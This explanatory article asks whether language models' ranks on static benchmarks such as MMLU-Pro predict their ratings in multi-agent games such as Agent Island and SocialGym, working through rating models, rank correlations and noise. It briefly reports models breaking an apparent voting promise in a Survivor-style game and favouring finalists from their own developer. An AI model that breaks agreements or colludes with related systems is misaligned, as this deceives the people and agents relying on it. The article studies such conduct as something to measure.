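# Static benchmarks and long-horizon multi-agent games: does a model's rank on one predict its behaviour on the other?

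## Static tests, multi-agent games and what it means for one to predict the other

Many public rankings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from static tests. A tester gives every model the same fixed list of questions, marks the answers against a key and ranks the models by the share they got right. Researchers have also built multi-agent games in which several models bargain, vote and bluff, so a model's result depends partly on who else is playing. How well a test score predicts a model's results in these games, or its behaviour during them, depends on which models one compares and what one counts as a result.

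### One question and one round

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which testers put to one model at a time. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example, with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, most of them offering ten possible answers. In one of its worked physics examples, the task is to find the magnification of a telescope with two converging lenses 100 cm apart and an eyepiece with a focal length of 20 cm. The two focal lengths must add up to the distance between the lenses, so the other is 80 cm, and 80 divided by 20 gives 4, which is option H. Whatever a model answers, the next question (about how much more light a telescope gathers than the eye) stays the same, and no other model's answer affects the mark. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, works in the same way.

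In a multi-agent game evaluation, several models act in a shared environment, and each one's result depends on what the others do. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) models such a game on the television contest *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous labels. In each round they talk privately in pairs, speak to the whole group and vote in secret, and the player with the most votes leaves. After five rounds two players remain, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

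In one logged game, five players were left in round 3, including QSZX, which had drawn three votes the round before. In its speech, QSZX pointed out that two rivals, PXBB and XTFR, had used nearly the same words about which behaviour to punish, and called this "coordination pretending to be principle". PXBB, XTFR and a third player, ZJLW, then voted QSZX out, and all three gave the accusation as a reason. After round 5, QSZX sat on the jury that chose between PXBB and XTFR, and PXBB won. There is no answer key for QSZX's speech, and it might have worked with four different opponents.

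Both kinds of test also need a harness, the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and prompts, and parses its answers or moves. The MMLU-Pro script searches each reply for a letter after the words "answer is". If that search and a second one fail, it picks an option at random. In the chess matches that Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues ran for *Game Arena* (2026), a model loses the game if it fails four times to produce a legal move. Both kinds of test therefore rank each model together with its harness.

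### Interactive, multi-agent, long-horizon

Agent Island differs from an exam in three respects, and people often run them together.

A test is interactive if what the model sees next depends on what it has just done. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes this kind of assessment from static evaluation, which uses fixed inputs. A test is multi-agent if other players' choices affect the result. A test is long-horizon if it requires many decisions, and early ones change the situations the model faces later.

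A test can have some of these properties without the others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The game is multi-agent, but neither player can respond to the other, and there are no later rounds. A model that runs a simulated shop by itself for months faces a long horizon but no rivals. A set of twelve thousand exam questions has practically no horizon, however long it takes to answer, because each question stands alone.

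There is no agreed number of decisions that makes a task long-horizon. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it needs. They distinguish this from context length, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and from long-term memory, whether information survives from one step or session to the next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that no universal definition works, because agents in physical settings can break down after a few actions, while web-browsing agents hold up over a similar number. Instead of counting steps, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers whether the outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting earlier dependencies or recovering from mistakes.

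That last approach suits games best, but it applies one label to runs of very different lengths. The full log of the Agent Island game above has 251 events. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A result from one may not hold for the other, so every finding should be reported with the number of rounds or days.

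τ²-Bench, which *OmniaBench* (2026) discusses alongside Vending-Bench, has a model deal with simulated customers under a company's rules. The customers are part of the test, not competitors. Chameleon is one of 22 games in the suite from *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026). Four of its five players know a secret word and give clues to prove it. The fifth, the Chameleon, does not know the word and has to blend in.

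| Test | Interactive | Multi-agent | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | no | no | no |
| τ²-Bench | yes | no | no (one service request at a time) |
| Chameleon | yes | yes | no (one round) |
| Vending-Bench | yes | no | yes |
| Agent Island | yes | yes | yes (five eliminations and a final) |

LMArena, a ranking site formerly called Chatbot Arena, does not fit neatly into this table. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site has no fixed list of questions or answer key, so it is not a static benchmark. Nor is it a game, since neither model's answer changes the situation the other faces. Its tables look like game rankings only because it uses the same mathematics to turn votes into scores. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that such votes tend to favour long-winded and flattering answers.

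### How games become rankings

An exam score is a simple percentage. Game results need more work, because a win over strong players should count for more than a win over weak ones. A rating is a skill estimate computed from who beat whom. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive skill number. If player A has skill *a* and player B has skill *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

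and the software looks for the skill numbers that best fit all the recorded results. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same thing through differences. If A's rating is D points above B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. For games with more than two players, the Plackett–Luce model divides a player's skill by the total skill at the table:

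P(A wins) = *a* / (sum of all players' skills)

Murphy's estimates, for example, put the skills of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.64, 3.10 and 2.86. In a game between just these three, each model's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total of 11.60, which gives 48.6%, 26.7% and 24.7%. In a duel with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 would win about 65% of the time (5.64 / 8.74), a lead of 104 Elo points. Against six opponents with a skill of 1 each, it would win 48% of games, compared with 14% for each player if all seven were equal.

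The classical Elo method updates ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the final ratings. To avoid this, He and colleagues fit all results at once. They also break each free-for-all into pairwise comparisons. Team games with secret roles are harder to rate. In Werewolf, two of eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to find them and vote them out. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put one model in all eight seats, the villagers won 57% of 500 games, even under rules chosen for balance. A raw win rate therefore mixes skill with the luck of the role, so the researchers estimate each model's contribution in each role separately. TrueSkill, another common rating system, handles teams and attaches an uncertainty to each player's rating.

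All these ratings are meaningful only relative to the pool of players that produced them. He and colleagues set the average of their ten models at 1000, while Game Arena's chess ratings set the weakest model at 0. An Elo rating of 1100 therefore can't be read on its own the way an exam score of 80% can, since the exam score doesn't depend on which other models were tested. This is one reason to compare the two kinds of test by rank.

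### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (the same order). Take five invented models:

| Model | Exam score | Exam rank | Game rating | Game rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 88% | 1 | 1090 | 2 | 1 |
| Beech | 86% | 2 | 1130 | 1 | 1 |
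| Cedar | 83% | 3 | 980 | 4 | 1 |
| Elm | 81% | 4 | 1020 | 3 | 1 |
| Fir | 60% | 5 | 780 | 5 | 0 |

With *n* models and no ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). The squares add up to 4, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two tests agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs.

With only five models, a rho of 0.8 is weak evidence that the two tests are related. There are 120 ways to order five models, and 8 of them give a rho of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree this well about one time in fifteen. A change in one model's result can also remove the correlation. If Ash came last in the game and the three models below it each moved up a place, rho would drop to −0.1.

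Much of the agreement comes from Fir, which does badly on every test. Without Fir, rho falls to 0.6, although the other models' play is unchanged. Correlations weaken when the models compared have similar scores, an effect called range restriction. A low rho may also mean that the game ranking would change if the same models played again (poor reliability), or that one of the tests does not measure what its makers say it measures (poor construct validity).

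### Skill and conduct

Everything so far concerns skill, meaning how well a model achieves the goal the game sets, which is usually to win or score. Conduct is what the model does on the way, such as whether it cooperates, lies, steals or keeps a promise, regardless of whether it wins. In the Agent Island game, when QSZX explained its vote in round 3, it wrote that it and PXBB had agreed that round not to vote against each other. PXBB voted against QSZX anyway and went on to win. The rating records the win. If QSZX's account is right, PXBB also broke a promise, which the rating doesn't measure.

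A disposition is a stable tendency towards one kind of conduct in a given type of situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for much the same thing and describes mathematically how it differs from ability. More ability is always better, and the chance of success on a question rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability passes the question's difficulty. This is essentially the Bradley–Terry curve with the question's difficulty in place of an opponent's rating, although a question, unlike an opponent, never adapts. For a propensity, the chance of success is highest within some band and falls when the level is too low or too high.

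Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both do worse on average than a model that takes the second. More caution helps only up to a point, so it makes little sense to rank models on caution from best to worst, as one ranks them on physics.

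Conduct is also easy to misread. In Chameleon, He and colleagues count how often players blurt out the secret word, and report this separately from who wins. But a model that gives the word away may be careless with secrets, or it may have failed to recognise that the Chameleon was listening. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing questions so easy that a wrong answer was unlikely to come from a lack of ability. Few games allow that explanation to be ruled out in this way. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, distinguishes what models can do from what they would do.

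### Three questions in one

"Does a model's exam rank predict how it will do among other models?" can now mean at least three things.

1. Does static rank predict game rank across a wide field, from weak models to strong ones? A rho over many models speaks to this directly, though a few very weak entrants can supply most of the agreement, as Fir did.
2. Does it do so among near-equals? Somebody choosing between the leading models has Ash, Beech, Cedar and Elm to choose from, and wants to know whether a two-point lead on an exam means anything at the table, or whether models that tie on the exam may be far apart in play.
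3. Does it predict conduct? Here the thing to compare with the exam is a count of lies, defections or kept promises, and a game rating cannot stand in for it. Exam rank could be an excellent guide to who wins and still give no hint of who can be trusted.

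## Why the two rankings might agree or part, and what disagreement would show

Models that do well on one static test tend to do well on most others, even when the tests have little in common. If a general ability causes this, it should also help in games, and the two rankings should agree. The rankings could also differ for several reasons, most of which aren't flaws in the static test.

### One factor behind many tests

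In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, which he attributed to a single general ability, *g*. To check how well a set of scores fits that idea, researchers look for the single weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the test-takers differ. With five tests, that sum would capture 100% of the variance if each person placed identically on all five tests, and little more than 20% if the tests were unrelated.

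Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a usual range of 40–60% for people, then repeats the analysis with language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) contain similar analyses, as does *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

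| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 exams in knowledge, science, maths and coding | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | all with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |

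The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's collection is the most varied, with tests of video understanding and computer use as well as exams, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. But every analysis finds one large factor and either a small second factor or none.

Epoch AI also publishes a ranking built on this regularity, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score rises from 0% towards 100% as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Scores from models tested on two benchmarks indicate which is harder, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

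Individual benchmarks agree less closely than the factor might suggest. The median rank correlation between pairs in Epoch AI's benchmark collection is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. So if a game's ranking correlated with an exam's at 0.7, the two would agree about as well as two exams typically do.

If the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in models' exam scores and 50% of the variance in their game scores, and the other influences on the two are unrelated, the correlation between the scores would be √0.75 × √0.50, or about 0.61. The 50% is a guess, but there is some evidence that game performance depends partly on the factor. Balrog, a set of single-player video games, has a weight of 0.27 in Epoch's main factor, close to the 0.30 of the science exam GPQA Diamond. Balrog is interactive and can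 run long, though it has no rival players.

The two rankings may agree partly because weak models misread the rules and lose track of the conversation, and a model that does either can't win a game. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large experiment in which bigger models were better at persuading people. Most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for simple matters such as staying on topic. If games work the same way, benchmark rank will separate the models that can play from those that can't, but be less useful for ranking those that can.

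Whether exam rank predicts game rank also depends on why the factor exists, and Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a model with more of it should also bargain and bluff better. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on everything their customers want. Exam rank would then predict game rank only to the extent that developers had also worked on the skills the games need. Epoch finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, borderline factor. Models that score high on it are good at computer tasks and weaker at vision and maths, and the top five are all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on coding agents.

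The factor may also reflect something simpler, such as model size or release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is often a proxy for size. In scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models, the dominant factor disappeared once Kearns modelled size separately from ability. Release date could matter because later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, though the factor's share fell only from 90% to 77% when Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark. Still, a high correlation between exams and games in a study of models from several years may show little more than that newer, bigger models do better at both.

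One general factor also doesn't rule out others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. After controlling for general capability, it found that one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance. Games could likewise have their own factor, which exams would only partly measure.

### Small errors over many steps

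In a long task, unlike an exam, one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any error makes the model fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish with probability 0.99^200, or 13%. At 99.5% per step the chance is 37%, nearly three times as high.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic round to find how long a task a model can manage. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate *s* is

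*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a 50% success rate, the formula gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 138 at 99.5%. It assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Under those assumptions, compounding widens the gap between two models but never reverses their order, so the model that is better per step is also better over 200 steps. But a test may not be precise enough to show which model is better. On a test of 1,000 single steps, one model would make about ten errors and the other about five, and roughly one time in eight, luck would leave them tied or in the wrong order.

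A true reversal needs error rates that change in the course of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, first proposed that agents working on research-engineering tasks fail at a constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew that proposal after the analyst Gus Hamilton showed that the risk of failure falls the longer an agent has been working. In Hamilton's model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h* succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability

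0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* = 1 means a constant risk and a lower *k* means a risk that falls faster. Hamilton's estimates are about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *h* set at one hour for everyone, the formula gives these success rates:

| | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (*k* = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
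| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The ranking on the short task is therefore reversed on the long one. Two models with different values of *k* could also swap places, but the estimates of *k* for AI agents are close together, so a swap is more likely between a model and a person. Ord adds that the data are limited and that another curve fits them slightly better.

A player can usually survive some errors in a game, unlike in a chain where any error is fatal. QSZX drew three votes in round 2 of the Agent Island game and still reached round 3. Opponents make mistakes too. The gap between 13% and 37% therefore illustrates how much a small difference can grow, but the gap should be smaller in most games. However, Sinha and colleagues found in experiments that a model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely, which makes results worse than the formula suggests.

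### Narrow fields and noisy scores

The invented models in the first section agreed less once the weakest one, Fir, had gone. The size of this effect, range restriction, is easy to work out. Suppose exam scores and game results correlate at 0.80 in a full field of models. The exam then accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in game results, and other things account for 36%. Now keep only the leading models, whose exam scores are spread a third as widely. Variance goes with the square of the spread, so the exam's contribution falls to a ninth of what it was, from 0.64 to 0.071. The other influences still contribute 0.36. The exam now accounts for 0.071 out of 0.431, or 16%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.41. In general, if the spread shrinks to a fraction *u*, a correlation of *r* becomes

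*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

provided the relationship is a straight line and the other influences are as strong among leading models as elsewhere.

Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested affects its own correlations. One benchmark in its collection covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark will put those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found the same effect within individual benchmarks. Small samples of questions agreed with the full benchmark more often on which of two models was better when the models' scores were further apart.

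It may also explain why the general factor seems to be weakening. Krakauer grouped the models by release date and measured how much of the variance on four exams the factor explained in each group. It was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the following six months, and 64% for the four after that. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are specialising. But when later models are added to the earlier ones instead of being grouped separately, the share on the same four exams stays above 90%. Splitting the models by period narrows the range of models in each group, which would weaken the factor even without specialisation, and a group of four is too small to tell the two explanations apart.

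Noise lowers correlations as well. Give each test a reliability between 0, if its results are pure luck, and 1, if a rerun would reproduce them exactly. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exam × reliability of game)

If the exam has a reliability of 0.95 and the game 0.60, a true correlation of 0.80 between them would appear as about 0.60, and a perfect correlation as about 0.75. Low reliability is a serious possibility for games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) needed about 150 runs per pairing before their comparisons became stable, whereas question-and-answer tests need around five.

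The two problems also compound each other, because narrowing the range of ability among the models doesn't reduce the luck in their scores. If the spread of true ability falls to a third with the same exam and game, the exam's reliability drops from 0.95 to 0.68 and the game's from 0.60 to 0.39. The true correlation is now 0.41, and the observed correlation would be 0.41 × √(0.68 × 0.39), or about 0.21. A researcher with a dozen models could not distinguish that from zero, although the underlying relationship is strong and neither test has changed.

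### Opponents and aims

In many games, the best way to play depends on the opposition, so the same two models can finish in either order against different pools of opponents. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to dare or swerve. Suppose a driver who dares gets 4 points if the other swerves and 0 if they crash, while a driver who swerves gets 3 if both swerve and 2 if the other dares. A model that always dares will then outscore one that always swerves if fewer than a third of opponents dare, and score lower if more than a third do.

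Mammadli and colleagues had ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) play single rounds of Chicken and four other games, with 300 runs per pairing. IBM's Granite 4.1 comes in three sizes, measured in billions of parameters. The 3B and 30B versions never dared, and came first and second of the ten. The 8B version dared in 96% of rounds and came last, though the same play would have put it first against opponents that always swerved. Across the five games, size correlated only weakly with results (0.37). If the general factor in exams largely reflects size, as Kearns suspects, this suggests that exam rank would also predict game results poorly, though ten models is a small sample.

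Some games are also non-transitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each wins 60% of the time against the one it beats, and players of the same type split their games evenly. In a ten-player pool with one A, eight Bs and one C, A wins 58% of its games, each B 50% and C 42%. If the pool instead has one A, one B and eight Cs, B wins 58%, each C 50% and A 42%. A has gone from first to last without playing any differently, and an exam ranking can match at most one of these orders. A rating system gives each player one number, so it can't represent the cycle. If all three types are equally common, it rates them equally and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match.

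Murphy's Agent Island results cast doubt on the assumption that skill is independent of the opposition, though they don't establish a cycle. In the final vote, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer than other models were. Among OpenAI models, the difference was 15.7 points. A finalist's chances therefore depend partly on who is on the jury, and Murphy acknowledges that this calls the rating model into question.

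Two equally able models may also aim for different outcomes. Suppose a model has to split $100 with a partner in each of ten rounds, and the partner will accept any offer of $30 or more. One model works this out, keeps $70 each round and finishes with $700. Another works it out just as quickly but chooses an even split and finishes with $500. A game scored by money ranks the first model higher, and anyone who treats that ranking as a measure of skill alone will think the second is less capable. The Granite results are open to the same doubt, because the 8B version may prefer risk or may have failed to work out what happens when both players dare.

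Skill has a general factor, but there is little sign that conduct does, which makes exams a less useful guide to a model's aims. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks of how safely models behave as agents, and its analysis did not support a common safety factor. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* cites a study in which Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in six environments. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, and they concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. Six models are very few for that conclusion, and noise in the counts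 would also pull the correlations towards zero. But if a ranking by conduct hardly carries over from one environment to the next, an exam score is unlikely to predict conduct.

### What a disagreement would show

Suppose a study does find that exam rank and game rank disagree. A critic of exams could argue as follows:

1. People read static tests as measures of general ability.
2. General ability should show in games.
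3. The two rankings disagree.
4. So that reading of the tests is wrong.

This is an argument about construct validity. In the 1950s, psychologists trying to validate personality tests worked out what a failed prediction can mean: the test may not measure the trait, the theory linking the trait to the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor way to check it. The failure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the test, the theory and the study each need their own evidence.

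The first premise is true of some scores and some readers. The Epoch Capabilities Index is explicitly a scale of general capability, and Kearns complains that researchers treat a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. Test makers often do little to prevent this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. Of those that defined what they were measuring, 48% used a contested definition. But a physics exam can be a good test of physics without measuring general ability. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes validation as an inquiry into what scores mean, so the same score may support one interpretation and not another.

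The second premise is the weakest. Not every game gives ability room to show. Mammadli and colleagues tested ten models on Colonel Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, and all ten scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. The models also have to be trying to win. And if Epoch's contingent world is the real one, "general ability" summarises the skills developers have chosen to train, so there is no particular reason why it should extend to a game nobody trained for. To decide between its two worlds, Epoch proposes finding an unusual task that models haven't seen in training and checking whether results on it follow the general factor. Multi-agent games are a natural candidate. If the two rankings disagreed, that would be evidence about what the general factor is, and wouldn't imply that the exams were badly made.

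Whether the third premise holds depends largely on what counts as disagreement. Exams correlate with one another at about 0.73, so a correlation of 0.7 between an exam and a game is not disagreement. Even a correlation of 0.2 among leading models may reflect a strong relationship, because the models are similar in ability and the game's results are noisy. To establish the premise, a study would need many models, a wide spread of ability and an estimate of how reliable each ranking is. Differences in format can also lower the correlation. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept, and games differ from exams in both task structure and scoring.

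Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers two different situations. One is over-interpretation of the benchmark score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid as a test of school maths, but are less satisfied with its use as a test of "logical reasoning". If a model does well on GSM8K and plays badly in a negotiation, GSM8K has still measured school maths correctly, and the mistake was to treat the score as a measure of broader ability.

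The other situation is a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to. In the analysis by Desai and colleagues, model rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Someone who uses that score to find the least biased model may instead pick the best reasoner. Finding this problem required a comparison with other bias tests, and game results couldn't have exposed it.

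Desai and colleagues also found that tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with one another as closely as tests of the same capability did. So a "reasoning" score may predict game results no better than a "knowledge" score, even though its label sounds more relevant to strategy.

### Contamination and saturation

A static ranking can also mislead because the test has aged. This happens in two ways, which call for different remedies.

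Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close variants of them. Suppose one model can really solve 70% of an exam and another 74%. If the first has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will score 20% + 0.8 × 70%, or 76%, and overtake the better model. The memorised answers won't help it in a game, and testing it on new questions would show how much of its score is real. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over time, since models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. They add that this can happen without any leak, because when everybody works to improve on one popular test, the methods that survive are the ones that suit it.

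Saturation means that the leading models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure differences in ability that may remain between them. By Krakauer's estimate, the best scores are levelling off at around 94% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and around 92% on GPQA Diamond. On a 200-question test, luck alone typically moves a score near 90% by about two points, which may be more than the gap between first and fifth place. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* shows the loss of precision with a simple calculation based on Epoch's index. If a model scores 95%, the estimate of its capability has a margin of 4 points instead of 0.75. The essay cautions that the calculation is least reliable near the maximum, where real scores vary less than it assumes. Fixing saturation requires harder questions, since new ones of the same difficulty would leave scores just as close to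 the maximum.

Contamination and saturation can occur separately, since a secret test can saturate and a leaked one may still be far from its ceiling. Contamination ranks particular models too high, while saturation leaves the order at the top to chance. In either case, the game's ranking could differ from the exam's because the game's is correct.

Murphy designed Agent Island to address both problems. There is no maximum score, since a new model can always beat the current leader, and opponents who adapt leave no fixed answers to memorise. But Murphy concedes that the ranking could still saturate if new models stopped getting better at the game. The logs of all 999 games are also public, so future models may train on them.

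## Correlations between static scores and game results across many models

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison of exams with multi-agent games. They had ten models play the 22 games in their suite, SocialGym, and compared the models' ratings with their scores on six static benchmarks. Over the 18 competitive games, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro scores. The median correlation between two exams of the same kind in Epoch AI's collection is also 0.79.

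Three other studies make similar comparisons. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play computer-generated betting games and compared the results with LMArena. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) put 52 models through a knockout tournament based on the television series *Squid Game*. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) uses single-player video games, so it shows the effect of interaction without rivals.

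| Study | Models compared | Games | Length | Outside score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 10 | 18 competitive games for two to six players | 1 to 12 rounds, or until enough players are out | MMLU-Pro | 0.79 |
| He and colleagues | 7 | the same | the same | LMArena | 0.54 |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | 11 | 50 betting games for two players | one deal, with two or three decisions each | LMArena | 0.75 |
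| Chen and colleagues | up to 52 | a knockout with six levels | up to 20 rounds per level | LMArena | 0.37 |
| *LMGAME-BENCH* | 8 | 5 single-player video games | until the game or level ends | 20 static benchmarks | strong for some pairs of game and benchmark |

These are all Spearman correlations except possibly the 0.37, whose type Chen and colleagues don't state. The 0.54 isn't in the SocialGym paper, but it can be calculated from the ratings and LMArena scores printed there.

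LMArena isn't a static benchmark, so the studies that rely on it give only indirect evidence about static benchmarks. The games are also short: even Werewolf in SocialGym lasts at most 40 turns. None of these figures is therefore good evidence about games that run for days.

### What ten models can establish

A correlation based on ten models has a wide margin of error. The usual way to estimate the margin is to convert the correlation *r* to

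*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. One then goes 1.96 standard errors either way and converts back. For 0.79, *z* is 1.07 and the standard error is 0.38, so *z* could be anything from 0.33 to 1.81. That puts the correlation between 0.32 and 0.95. The method is only approximate for rank correlations, but the margin is so wide that this hardly matters. Narrowing it to about 0.1 either way would take nearly 60 models.

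The result also depends heavily on a few models. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scores 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, just ahead of Google's Gemma3-27B, which is nearly seven times its size. Qwen3-4B ranks fourth of ten on MMLU-Pro but eighth in the games, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o are the top two on both measures, and Qwen3-1.7B is last on both. Without those three, the correlation would be only about 0.4. MMLU-Pro scores evidently separate GPT-5-mini from Qwen3-1.7B, but these data don't show that they can predict how the models in between rank in the games.

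The correlation between LMArena and the betting games is similar, at 0.75, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.93 across eleven models. The six models that win the most chips are also the top six on LMArena, and Llama 3.3 70B is last on both. Within the top six, the correlation is −0.37. The 0.75 therefore comes from separating strong models from weak ones, though six models with overlapping ratings can't establish a negative relationship.

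Some of the disagreement also comes from the way the games are scored. Shadarevian and colleagues rate models by the chips they win. When they rated the same matches by wins and losses, the two rankings correlated at only 0.77. LMArena's ranking correlates with the chip ranking almost as strongly as the win-loss ranking does.

### Which games follow the exam

He and colleagues sort their games into five families, and the 0.79 does not show the large differences between them. Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf and Chameleon, have secret teams. In social strategy games, such as their version of *Survivor*, players form open alliances and vote one another out. In competitive normal-form games, such as Chicken and rock-paper-scissors, players choose simultaneously in each of 5 to 12 rounds. Bluffing games include Liar's Dice and Coup. The two competitive economic games are Bargaining and the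 card-trading game Bohnanza.

| Family | Competitive games | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | 95% interval | Reliability of the game ranking | Median model's lead over random play (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.91 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.55 | 121 |
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.95 | 0.94 | 205 |
| Normal-form | 4 | 0.56 | −0.11 to 0.88 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.75 | 0.90 | 32 |
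| Economic | 2 | −0.05 | −0.66 to 0.60 | 0.68 | 99 |

The correlations for social strategy and bluffing are calculated from the published scores, and the paper reports the other three. The intervals are wide and mostly overlap. If the game families are treated as independent, the correlations for hidden-role and economic games differ by about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to suggest a real difference. Those for hidden-role and normal-form games differ by only about 0.9 standard errors.

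Noisy game ratings can't explain the low correlations. The bluffing ranking is nearly as reliable as the hidden-role one. In the economic games, a reliability of 0.68 would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.66, well above the observed −0.05.

A better explanation for the normal-form games is that they leave little room for skill. In rock-paper-scissors, no player can expect to win more often than they lose against an opponent who chooses at random. Across the normal-form games, the median model's lead over a random player corresponds to a 51% chance of winning, compared with 76% in hidden-role games.

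The economic games separate GPT-5-mini from every other model, but they don't reliably separate the other nine from each other. The correlation of −0.05 therefore depends mainly on the unreliable ordering of those nine.

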